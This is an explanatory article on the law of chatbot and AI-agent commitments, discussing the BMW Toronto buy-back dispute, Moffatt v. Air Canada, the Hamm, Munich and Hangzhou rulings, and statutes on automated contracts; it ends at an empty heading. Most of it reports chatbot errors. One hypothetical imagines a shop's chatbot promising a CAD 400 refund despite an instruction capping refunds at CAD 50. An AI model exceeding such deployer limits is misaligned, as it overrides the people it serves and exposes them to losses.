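# When a company's AI agent makes a promise: apparent authority and binding commitments

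## What does it mean for a chatbot to commit a company?

A chatbot is software that answers a company's customers in conversation. An AI agent is software built on a language model that can take actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as produce text. Either may tell a customer something that the deployer, the company that put it in front of customers, never approved, such as a nonexistent discount. A chatbot commits a company when the law holds the deployer to such a statement, by making it either keep the promise or pay for the customer's loss. Courts and tribunals decide these disputes under contract, agency, misrepresentation and consumer protection law, nearly all of which predates language models.

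A 2026 dispute in Toronto illustrates most of the difficulties. Zack Giacomelli had bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from the dealership BMW Toronto in 2023. When it developed serious problems, he asked the dealer online whether it would buy the car back. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* recounts that an AI chatbot, texting as "Quinn from BMW Toronto", offered him CAD 27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. When he asked for more, Quinn replied that the higher figure seemed reasonable and that "the team" would consider it, then added, "Let's lock in today at 3:30." Moments later, according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*, a sales consultant phoned to revoke the offer. He explained that Quinn was an AI chatbot and had made a mistake, and said the dealer would pay about CAD 20,000 instead.

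Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000* notes that the chatbot had never identified itself as AI. The dealer's sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, told the broadcaster CBC that an employee's miscommunication had led the system to treat the loan balance as the dealer's buy-back price. After CBC called, the dealer reinstated the original offer, Giacomelli accepted it at once, and no court ruled on the matter. The entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), is dated 11 June.

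The accounts that followed CBC's story disagree on some details. Jalopnik and AutoSpies put the counter-offer at CAD 28,500, and The Autopian puts it at CAD 28,000, but the difference has no legal significance. The Miami Herald's version, in which the customer accepts the chatbot's offer outright, would matter more, but it is probably a slip. Edelstein (2026), in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, reports that the lawyer CBC consulted assumed the customer had not accepted. That lawyer's firm, TC Walker Lawyers, describes something more formal than an exchange of texts. In its *Contracts & Artificial Intelligence*, a human sales consultant sends the customer an AI-generated written quote, good until 29 May 2026, and the dealer revokes it within minutes. If a person did send the quote, the case is much less novel, because the dealer was disowning its own employee's message.

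### Offer, acceptance and outward appearance

A contract begins with an offer, a proposal that becomes binding once the other side accepts it. Acceptance means agreeing to the terms as they stand. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (Helms, Krieser and Wolf, 2024) lists the other requirements: sufficiently definite terms, parties with the legal capacity to contract, and consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange. A car for CAD 27,162.79 is definite enough and there is consideration, but acceptance is a problem.

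A customer who answers an offer by asking for more has rejected it and proposed new terms. UCDA's *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, written for Ontario's used-car dealers by their trade association, concludes that Giacomelli therefore had no contract, since he never accepted the first offer and the salesperson promptly withdrew it. Ontario courts treat counter-offers this way, as Gardiner Roberts' *Agreement of Purchase and Sale not binding* confirms in its report of another failed sale. If the dealer refused the higher figure, the customer could not legally accept the original one unless the dealer renewed that offer, although Jalopnik supposed he could.

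But the association's analysis does not address the reply to the counter-offer, which called the new figure reasonable and set a time to "lock in" the deal. That reply may have been an acceptance. If so, the dealer owed the counter-offer price, which is more than it eventually agreed to pay.

In common-law courts, whether a message was an acceptance depends on how it appeared, not on what the sender privately had in mind. In a 2021 case about a church that had expelled several members, the Supreme Court of Canada restated the test as whether a reasonable person would conclude from the parties' conduct that they intended a legally binding agreement. Judges may also consider the surrounding circumstances, and the Court thought this intention more likely where property or employment is at stake. Small signals can be enough, and according to BLG (2025), a Canadian law firm, the British Columbia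 case *Ross v. Garvey* is now a precedent for forming a contract by emoji. Software has no intention, but a court can still apply the test to a chatbot by asking how the company's messages looked to the person who received them.

Bennett Jones' *When Does an Email Form a Legally Binding Agreement* takes three factors from litigation between the Canucks hockey club and Canon. Courts looked at whether the emails contained all the essential terms, whether the agreement still needed someone's approval, and whether a reasonable bystander would think the parties meant to bind themselves. Quinn's texts named the car, a price and a time, but they also mentioned a team that would consider the figure, which suggests that approval was still to come. The lawyer CBC consulted thought the appointment made it reasonable to believe that an agreement was in place. A court could have ruled for either side,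 though the dealer perhaps had a slightly better chance.

If the quote did run until 29 May, the customer could also argue that he was entitled to rely on that date. TC Walker Lawyers raise this argument without assessing it. It is weak at common law, because a promise to keep an offer open does not usually bind unless the other side has given something in return.

### Whose promise was it?

All of this assumes that Quinn's words count as the dealer's. When a human salesperson makes a deal, the law of agency determines whether the salesperson's words bind the dealership. The dealership is the principal, the person or company on whose behalf someone else acts. The salesperson is a legal agent, who has the power to change the principal's legal position towards third parties. That power may come from actual authority, which the principal has given, or from apparent authority, which a third party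 reasonably believes the principal has given because of something the principal said or did.

Shadbolt's explanation to CBC concerned actual authority. He said the dealer had never programmed Quinn to negotiate contracts on its own, only to relay buy-back offers that humans had generated. The customer could see none of this, only the dealership's name and a price. The explanation also helps the dealer less than it might seem to, because Quinn was set up to pass on prices and did so, but with the wrong number.

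Software is not a person, so the agency rules need some adjustment to fit it. Ian Kerr's article *Spirits in the Material World* set out two approaches. One treats electronic devices as legal persons in their own right. The other, called attribution, treats them as extensions of the people and companies that use them, so that what a machine did counts as the act of a particular person or company. Legislation tends to favour attribution. Under section 20 of Ontario's *Electronic Commerce Act, 2000*, an individual and an "electronic agent" can form a contract by interacting. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other electronic means that starts or answers acts without review by an individual at the time. The word "agent" here refers to a tool, not a legal agent. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, on automated transactions, has a similar rule.

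These provisions remove one of the objections the UCDA raises in its article, where it doubts whether a chatbot can bind a dealership without the registration that human salespeople must hold. A dealer may face discipline under the registration rules, but the Electronic Commerce Act does not make registration a condition of forming a contract. The association also says that Ontario law required a signed written contract, but it cites no provision. Sections 39 and 40 of the province's dealer regulation, *O. Reg. 333/08* (2008), do require signatures when a dealer sells a car to a customer, but here the dealer was buying.

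Several reporters thought Canadian law had already decided the case for the customer, because in 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. That ruling helps on attribution, since it treats a chatbot's words as the company's, but not on acceptance. The passenger won on negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal never had to decide whether anyone had accepted an offer. He had also received a different kind of message from the one Quinn sent.

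### Statements, offers and completed acts

The Air Canada chatbot described the airline's policy incorrectly, telling the passenger that he could claim the reduced fare after buying his ticket. Lawyers call such a statement a representation, which is a statement of fact that someone may rely on. Statements about what a company's policy is are included. A representation is true or false when the customer reads it. Customers usually complain that they believed a false one and spent money as a result.

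An offer or a discount concerns what a company will do. Quinn's figure of CAD 27,162.79 was a proposal, so it was neither true nor false, and the legal question is whether it became a contract before the dealer withdrew it. One message can both state a fact and make a promise. "You qualify for a full refund" reports a rule and also sounds like a promise to pay. A customer has no reason to care which it is, but a lawyer must, because a false report and a broken promise lead to different claims and often to different sums.

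Once an act is complete, such as a refund that has been paid, the customer has nothing to enforce. The company must instead find a legal ground for recovering the money, and few companies would try for a small sum. A coupon falls between an offer and a completed act, because the system has issued the code but it is worth something only if the company honours it later.

A chatbot can invent a policy or misapply a real figure. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text in front of it, a process that does not itself look up the company's rules. Deployers usually give the model policy documents along with the customer's question, so that the likeliest answer is one that follows them. Where the documents are unclear or don't cover the question, the model still produces a fluent answer, and the policy it states tends to resemble those of many other companies,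 which is why an invented refund period sounds so plausible. In Quinn's case, the number was real but the system misapplied it. The customer could not have detected either kind of error from the wording.

To let a chatbot issue refunds, the deployer connects the model to other software. The model writes a structured request, with an order number and an amount, for example, and an ordinary program carries it out. The deployer can set limits in that program, such as rejecting any refund above CAD 50 or holding it until an employee approves it. A chatbot without such connections can only send messages, but it can still do harm because people make contracts with words. Nothing checks those messages before they reach the customer unless the deployer builds a check.

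*It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), an editorial in the trade magazine Canadian Auto Dealer, argues that oversight of an AI system should depend on the risk of the task. Under this approach, a system may answer routine questions and schedule appointments with little oversight, but should not make a binding purchase offer or commit dealership funds without defined controls and human approval. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the BMW case shows that it has a gap, because the appointment, which the editorial counts among the harmless tasks, was what made the deal look closed.

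### Four legal routes

A customer who wants to hold a company to its chatbot's words has four main routes.

- Contract by attribution treats the chatbot's message as the company's own and then requires what every contract requires: offer, acceptance, consideration and an outward intention to be bound.
- Apparent authority requires that something the company said or did gave the customer reasonable grounds to believe that the promise came from someone with power to make it.
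- Misrepresentation, in its negligent form, requires a false statement made carelessly by a company that owed the customer a duty of care, on which the customer reasonably relied and so lost money.
- A consumer statute requires whatever its own text lists, commonly a misleading statement or an unfair practice in trade, and often without proof of a contract or of carelessness.

Giacomelli's chances would have varied considerably with the legal theory he used. A contract claim depended entirely on the "lock in" message. Apparent authority initially seems to fit his facts better, because the dealer gave the chatbot a human first name, added the dealership's name and let it quote prices. But the doctrine developed around human legal agents, and even a salesperson with full authority to buy cars would not have bound the dealer to an offer that the customer had not accepted.

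A misrepresentation claim would have done little for him, because the consultant corrected the error within moments, before the customer had sold the car, turned down another buyer or otherwise acted on the figure. The Air Canada passenger, by contrast, had already paid for his flights. Section 36(12) of Ontario's dealer regulation forbids a dealer to advertise a car at a price unless the car is available at that price. It covers advertisements of cars for sale, not a private text offering to buy one. A chatbot on a dealer's website that quoted too low a price for a car on the lot would be a closer case, because its answer to one customer might count as an advertisement.

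## What have courts and tribunals decided about chatbot statements?

Four decisions from 2024 to 2026 address whether a company is responsible for what its automated system told people. One is the Air Canada ruling, which several reporters applied to the BMW dispute.

| Where and when | What the system stated | Law applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, February 2024 | An airline's chatbot said passengers could claim a discount after flying | Negligent misrepresentation | Airline pays CAD 812.02 |
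| Hangzhou, December 2025 | A general-purpose chatbot promised 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong | Declaration of intent, and liability for fault | Claim dismissed |
| Hamm, May 2026 | A beauty company's chatbot gave two doctors specialist titles they do not hold | Unfair competition | Injunction |
| Munich, May 2026 | Google's AI Overviews linked a publisher to scams | A company's right to its reputation | Interim injunction |

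None of the four enforced a contract. Only the Hangzhou court had to decide whether a chatbot's promise bound the company, and it ruled that the promise did not.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer, reproduced in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), was that people who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate if they submitted a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the site, which stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

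Moffatt booked the outbound flight that day and the return flight on 16 November, both at full price, and applied for the discount on 17 November. An Air Canada employee had said by telephone that the reduced fare would be about CAD 380 each way, but there was no evidence that they discussed applying afterwards. In February 2023 the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The two sides never agreed on a refund.

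Moffatt and an Air Canada employee argued the case without lawyers, and the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, decided it on written submissions. Moffatt had not named a legal theory, and Rivers read the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. He found that Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer.

His reasoning on the chatbot is in five short paragraphs, 27 to 31. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Because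 he attributed the chatbot's statements to the airline in this simple way, Rivers did not need to ask whether software can be a legal agent, and he never mentioned apparent authority.

Rivers then found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had not explained why the linked page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. For the same reason, Moffatt's reliance on the answer was reasonable. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

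Air Canada's remaining defence was its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers. The airline described those terms but did not file them, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. The decision therefore leaves open whether a suitable term would have defeated the claim, which is a question for the law on disclaimers.

Rivers based the damages on the position Moffatt would have been in without the false statement. He took CAD 380 as the reduced fare each way, since the airline had offered no other figure, and added airport charges and taxes to reach CAD 979.48 for the trip. He subtracted that from the CAD 1,630.36 he recorded as paid and awarded the difference, CAD 650.88. Interest of CAD 36.14 and tribunal fees of CAD 125 brought the total to CAD 812.02.

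The decision's addition is slightly wrong. The two tickets cost CAD 794.98 and CAD 845.38, for a total of CAD 1,640.36, and the reduced outbound ticket comes to CAD 464.23, not CAD 474.23. Using the decision's own inputs, the damages should have been CAD 670.88, so Moffatt was awarded CAD 20 too little.

The tribunal compensated a loss, which on these facts equaled the discount that the chatbot had described. A correct answer would have led to the same figure, because a passenger who knew the rule could have asked for the reduced fare before flying. Since the two amounts match, the award can look like an order to keep a promise. *AI Gone Wild*, a newsletter from the law firm Manatt, drew roughly that lesson and told companies that they would most likely be "bound" by a chatbot's advice.

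The decision also carries little legal weight. The tribunal handles small claims, and its rulings do not bind courts. Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Disputes over sums this small tend to go to bodies whose rulings bind only the parties. The Dutch financial complaints body Kifid (2026), for example, considered a complaint from a bank customer who had moved her current account balance into savings on a chatbot's advice. She and the bank had agreed beforehand to be bound by the ruling.

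Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets that the tribunal said little about why Air Canada was negligent. He suggests that the airline could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that a wrong answer does not necessarily show negligence. The airline also does not seem to have relied on any website terms. Sookman regards the principle behind the ruling as well established. A British Columbia judge had already held, in *Century 21 v. Rogers*, that a company does not avoid liability for an act by automating it, and an American court, in *State Farm v. Bockhorst*, held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had made.

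Moffatt may not be a case about AI. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an airline spokesperson said the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI was available. The tribunal heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked. If it was choosing from prepared answers, somebody probably wrote the misleading sentence in advance. It is easy to hold a company to a sentence that its own staff or supplier wrote, but a language model may produce a false sentence that nobody wrote.

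### The Hamm ruling on a company's own chatbot

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm dealt with a case about a chatbot's false claims about doctors' qualifications. Aesthetify, a German company that offers minor cosmetic procedures, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and offered appointments. Its managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", and neither has completed specialist training. On 3 April 2025, somebody asked the chatbot whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were and offered an appointment. In response to two more questions, it gave them two other titles, neither of which exists in Germany.

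Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, has published the judgment. According to Aesthetify, its contractor had given the chatbot only the company's web pages and standard answers, none of which contained the false titles. The company argued that the answers were not its conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities and no human had decided what it would say.

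The judges rejected this and held that German unfair competition law covers any conduct connected with selling, including conduct carried out by software. They relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about a program that assembled contracts from customers' answers. That program used blocks of text that people had written, and the judges acknowledged that the chatbot might not. They thought the difference unimportant because, in both cases, people had decided to put the system online and no human took part in the individual exchange.

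The judges gave most weight to the company's control over the chatbot. After the association's warning letter, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, then brought it back with an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist titles and a filter that blocked the word. The judges took this as proof that the company could steer what the chatbot said. *A chatbot gone astray*, a commentary by the law firm Härting, concludes that output counts as the operator's own conduct as long as the operator can sufficiently influence the system. Few companies could fall outside that test, since even one that cannot adjust its supplier's software can switch it off.

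Aesthetify was liable even though a contractor had built the chatbot, because the same statute made the company responsible for the contractor. The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even if the law had required proof of carelessness, because people considering cosmetic surgery were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications and the company could easily have prevented the wrong answer before launch.

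Finally, Aesthetify argued that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes and checks what they say. Sookman had raised the same doubt in 2024, asking in National Magazine whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system known to be unreliable. The Hamm judges disagreed, writing that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's and that a company that expected customers to distrust its chatbot would not have installed one. They cited no survey or study for the first claim, which may not hold for every kind of customer, but the second is harder to dispute. The judges left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a wrong answer with a loaded question.

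The court forbade Aesthetify to repeat the three claims, with fines of up to EUR 250,000 for each breach, and ordered it to pay EUR 260 for the warning letter. The association did not have to show that any patient had believed the chatbot or lost money. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice on the new question of attribution.

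DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Canadian and Hamm rulings together as signs that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, for what chatbots say on their websites. This describes Hamm reasonably well but Moffatt less so, because Rivers found carelessness, even if he needed very little evidence for it. DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision by 15 June 2026. However, a California statute passed in 2025, AB 316, addresses part of the problem by stopping a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute whether the system caused the harm, or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

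### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court held Google responsible for AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above Google's search results, even though they are not a customer service channel. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), case 26 O 869/26, someone searched in January 2026 for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The resulting summary began by answering yes. It connected the publisher with subscription traps and frequent name changes, drawing on information about unrelated companies. None of the linked pages connected those companies with the publisher.

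In Germany, a search engine normally becomes responsible for what other people's pages say only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should apply to its overview because it merely summarised such pages. The court disagreed because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the sources. Only Google could influence the algorithms, so the court treated the text as Google's own statement. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the theory of liability unusual, though not the falsehood itself.

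Google also argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges answered that readers' ability to disprove a statement does not usually free its author from liability. German courts already apply this principle to readers who see only the headlines on a front page. The overview was complete in itself and did not indicate that it might be unreliable. If users had to check every link, the feature would also lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it. The Hamm judges had reasoned similarly about Aesthetify's decision to install a chatbot.

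The publisher and its subsidiary complained to Google on 2 February 2026, but a search eight days later still produced a largely similar summary. A first-instance court granted an interim injunction but refused part of what they had asked for. The case concerned a company's reputation. The publisher had not relied on the overview, and nobody claimed that Google had promised anything. The case matters to customers because it suggests that a company may have to answer for a sentence that its system composed from other people's pages, even though no employee wrote it.

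### The Hangzhou ruling on a chatbot's promise

Attribution makes a false statement the company's own, but a promise also requires an apparent intention to be bound. The Hangzhou Internet Court considered that intention in a case against a technology company that ran a general-purpose chatbot app on its own language model. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, describes the case in detail. On 29 June 2025 a user asked the app about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about one of the campuses. When he objected, its reply still stated that the campus existed and added that it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about USD 14,400) if the answer was wrong. After he showed it the university's official admissions information, it generated a reply that acknowledged the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

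The user sued, though only for 9,999 yuan. He argued that the false information had misled him and that the app had promised compensation. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reports that he had been looking up the university for a sibling and that the app had given the wrong location for the main campus. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes the campus as wholly invented, a difference that would not have changed the outcome.

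Under Chinese law, the test is whether a promise is a "declaration of intent", an outward expression of a will to create legal consequences. The court gave four reasons why this promise was not the company's declaration of intent.

- An AI system is not a person in civil law, so it cannot act as the company's messenger, legal agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey an intention of its own.
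- Neither general social attitudes nor trade practice made it reasonable to rely on a promise that the system had generated at random.
- Nothing showed that the company had outwardly agreed to be bound by what the system produced.

The court's view that software cannot be a legal agent would apply to every chatbot in China, but its other three reasons depend on what the company did with its system and how that looked to users. The court therefore did not hold that a chatbot's promise can never bind a company. Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes that AI providers are not bound by hallucinated promises. Her conclusion is as broad as Manatt's opposite claim, and it goes further than the court's reasons support.

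The user also argued that false information had harmed him. The court classed the app as a service, not a product, so he had to show that the company was at fault. The court thought strict liability would suit neither the technology nor the industry. It reasoned that a chatbot's answers have no fixed purpose against which anyone could check their quality, that they are not usually dangerous, and that the provider has limited ability to predict them. It also feared that a stricter rule would hold back the development of AI.

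The court then described three duties of a provider. The first is to screen strictly for illegal content. The second is to warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, with an immediate warning where important interests are at stake. The third is to improve accuracy with the technical measures usual in the industry, such as retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents before the system answers. The company had placed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval, and the court found no fault on its part.

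The claim would have failed anyway. The user said he had missed a chance to apply and spent money checking the facts, but he offered no evidence of either. The court also found that the false answer had not materially affected his decision about where to apply.

The ruling is final because neither side appealed. It is usually dated January 2026, when newspapers reported it, but lawyers from King & Wood Mallesons, writing in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), date it to December 2025, citing the court's announcement of 29 December. The court had not published the full judgment when they wrote, so outsiders know its reasoning from summaries. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, expects it to be a useful reference for later cases, but an ordinary first-instance judgment does not bind other Chinese courts.

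### Do Moffatt and Hangzhou conflict?

The Hangzhou user's claim would probably have failed before the Canadian tribunal too, despite the apparent conflict between the two decisions. Both he and Moffatt received wrong answers from chatbots, but only Moffatt, in the Canadian case, recovered any money. The 90-day statement to Moffatt is comparable to the false answer about the campus in the Chinese case, not to the promise of 100,000 yuan. Moffatt bought two tickets after reading the airline's answer. The Hangzhou user disputed the app's answer during the conversation and could not prove a loss.

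The companies also differed in how well they could check or prevent false answers. Air Canada had written its bereavement policy and could compare the chatbot's answer with it. The Hangzhou company ran a chatbot that people could ask about anything, and according to King & Wood Mallesons, the court thought that checking every answer for accuracy was not technically feasible. Aesthetify could prevent the false titles with one instruction and a filter because it could foresee the question, but no company can prepare that way for every question about every university.

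The Munich ruling complicates this distinction between a seller's channel and a general assistant. Google's overviews also cover every subject, but the court thought Google could at least compare them with the pages they drew on. However, unlike the Hangzhou user, the publisher was a third party that no warning to users could have protected, it had already told Google about the error, and it wanted to stop the statements rather than get compensation.

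Suppose Air Canada's chatbot had promised CAD 20,000 if its answer about bereavement fares was wrong. Under Rivers's reasoning, Moffatt would still have recovered only the fare difference, because that was the only loss. A contract claim for the rest would have required showing that a reasonable customer would think the airline was seriously offering such a bet, which is very unlikely. The Hangzhou court rejected the promise before it partly for the same reason, so the two approaches agree on extravagant promises.

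The approaches could lead to different results if an airline's chatbot gave the 90-day answer to a passenger in China. Under the Hangzhou approach, the airline could defend itself by proving that it had displayed clear warnings and used the usual technical measures. Rivers did not say whether he would have accepted this defence, because Air Canada never offered it. But he saw no reason customers should have to double-check a company's website, and the Hamm judges rejected much the same argument for making customers check. In a comment printed beside the newspaper's report, the head of the Hangzhou court's cross-border trade division advised the public to verify what generative AI tells them and to treat it as an aid rather than an authority.

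That difference in attitude is real but may be smaller in practice, because the comment concerned generative AI in general, not a shop's statements about its own prices. Cheng Xiao reads the judgment as making the duty of accuracy depend partly on the available technology and the effect of the content. A Chinese court could therefore demand more of an airline explaining its own refund rules than of a general assistant answering questions about universities.

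Neither ruling covers a chatbot that promises something its seller might well offer, such as a discount, a refund or a price for a used car. Air Canada's chatbot described a policy, and the Hangzhou app was not selling anything to do with universities. Three of the Hangzhou court's four reasons would be weak in a case against BMW Toronto. The dealership used software as a tool to convey an intention when it set up Quinn to pass on buy-back offers, and letting Quinn text under the dealership's name looks like an outward sign that it was willing to be bound. Dealers often make such offers, so a customer has more reason to take one seriously than a bet about a campus. The dealer could still object that software cannot be its legal agent.

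## Can software be a company's legal agent?

Software cannot be a legal agent under current law, so BMW Toronto could correctly object to treating Quinn as one. The objection would not help it much, because a court that agreed would most likely treat Quinn as a tool, and a company that sends a message with a tool has sent the message itself. Some scholars would still apply ideas from agency law to software, and a few would make software a legal person with its own rights and duties.

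Whether the law treats a chatbot as a tool, a legal agent or a person matters most when the chatbot does something its deployer forbade. Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot never to promise a refund of more than CAD 50, and the chatbot promises a customer CAD 400. The chatbot's legal status partly determines whether the shop can rely on its instruction.

### Software as a tool

American judges were treating computers as tools long before companies used chatbots to serve customers. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake. Alfred Bockhorst of Kansas had let his car insurance lapse on 24 August 1969 by not paying the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a check for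 six months' premium to Richard Dame, State Farm's local agent, then went to see Dame and told him about the accident. Dame collected the letter at about 1 p.m. He told Bockhorst he was not sure State Farm would reinstate the policy, and sent the check to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment.

On Monday 6 October, Dame told State Farm's claims adjuster for the area. The adjuster investigated, doubted that Bockhorst was covered, and telephoned the claims superintendent in Columbia. The superintendent also had doubts and told his counterpart in the policy service division, where Dame had sent the check, that there was a question about coverage. Meanwhile, that division entered the payment in its computer as usual. Nobody had entered the time of the payment or the fact of the accident, so the computer issued a notice reinstating the policy from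 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm mailed the notice on 10 October. It did not tell Bockhorst until 18 November that, in its view, the policy had started at 1 p.m., about twelve hours after the accident.

State Farm asked the courts to declare that it owed nothing. Bockhorst had hidden nothing and the trial judge found no fraud, so the case depended on whether State Farm had waived its right to refuse cover for an accident that had already happened. Under Kansas law, a company waives a right if it knows all the facts and intentionally gives the right up. State Farm argued that its policy service division had learned of the accident only after the payment was in the computer and staff could no longer remove it. It argued that the reinstatement was therefore an unavoidable result of the computer's processes, which nobody had intended.

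The judges disagreed. They acknowledged that Dame's knowledge might not have counted as State Farm's under Kansas law, since he was only a local agent. But the adjuster and the claims superintendent had greater responsibilities, and both knew the facts by 6 October, four days before the notice went out. State Farm could not excuse itself by saying that one division didn't know what another knew. Judge Murrah blamed the employees, writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." The reinstatement could have been avoided, because State Farm conceded that the payment would never have gone into the computer if Dame had mentioned the accident.

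The case is good authority that a company cannot blame its computer, but it helps a chatbot's customer less than that sentence suggests. The court found waiver because of what several employees knew before the notice went out. When a chatbot promises a refund overnight, usually no employee knows that the customer exists, so a waiver argument would probably fail. A contract claim would not require that knowledge, because it depends on how the message would look to an outside observer.

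Murrah also assumed that a computer operates only on the information and directions that its programmers supply. This fits an insurer's billing system of 1969, but nobody writes a language model's sentences or the rules that produce them. The tool view can hold without this assumption, because people still choose to deploy the model to customers. The Hamm judges relied on that choice when they held Aesthetify responsible for its chatbot.

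### Statutes on automated contracts

American legislatures later wrote the tool view into statute. Every state except New York has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law. Its definition of an "electronic agent", which the law firm Proskauer quotes, closely resembles the one in Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act and easily covers a customer service chatbot.

Under section 14 of the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one, for example when the individual clicks a button knowing that the click will complete a purchase. The section leaves the terms to ordinary contract law. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* introduces the click example with the word "including", so the rule can also cover a conversation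 without any button. But a court would still have to find an offer and an acceptance in the messages, because section 14 only removes the objection that no human took part.

According to the Act's official commentary, if nobody was present, the company's intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. As Proskauer points out, this assumes that whoever programs the machine and whoever uses it want the same thing, and with AI they may not. One company may train the language model, another may build the chatbot, and a third may put it on a website. Proskauer is worried about consumers whose shopping assistants favor the developer's business partners, where the conflict is real. The objection is weaker for a shop that chose its own chatbot supplier, because the shop, unlike its customer, can complain to the supplier.

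The commentary also makes users responsible for their tools on the ground that a tool has "no independent volition of its own". Its drafters accepted that more autonomous programs might come and that courts could take account of them. A company that relied on this concession to argue that its AI agent is more than a tool would still face the Act's prefatory note, which states that the actions of machines that people program and use will bind the user. A federal statute, E-SIGN, does not go as far. It protects contracts made through electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and leaves it to other law to decide when that is so.

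An international text answers the question of attribution more directly. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, known as UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a draft for national legislatures and has no force until one of them enacts it. Article 5 of UNCITRAL's text prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed what the system did. Article 7 then supplies the rules on attribution:

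- If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies between them.
- Otherwise, an action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
- An unexpected outcome is not, by itself, a reason to deny attribution.
- Other law decides what legal consequences follow.

In the guide that accompanies the text, UNCITRAL (2025) says a court should identify the user by looking for the person with the strongest link to the action. The court should consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited from what it did, the nature of the contract and the usual practice in the trade. The user need not have known about the particular action. A shop that rents its chatbot from a supplier would therefore normally be the user, and any claim it had against the supplier would be separate.

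Under these rules, the promise of CAD 400 is the shop's action even though the shop had forbidden it. The shop may still not have to pay, because UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability. It leaves complaints about unexpected outputs to contract law, especially the rules on mistake. Article 8, which is optional, gives the company a defense if the customer knew or should have known that the company did not expect the action.

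The drafters referred to a system's "actions" and avoided the word "decision" because it might imply that the system had a will of its own. The guide describes automated systems as tools without independent will or legal personality. It also notes that article 7 does not displace agency law, but that remark concerns people who use such systems on someone else's behalf.

### Why software is not a legal agent

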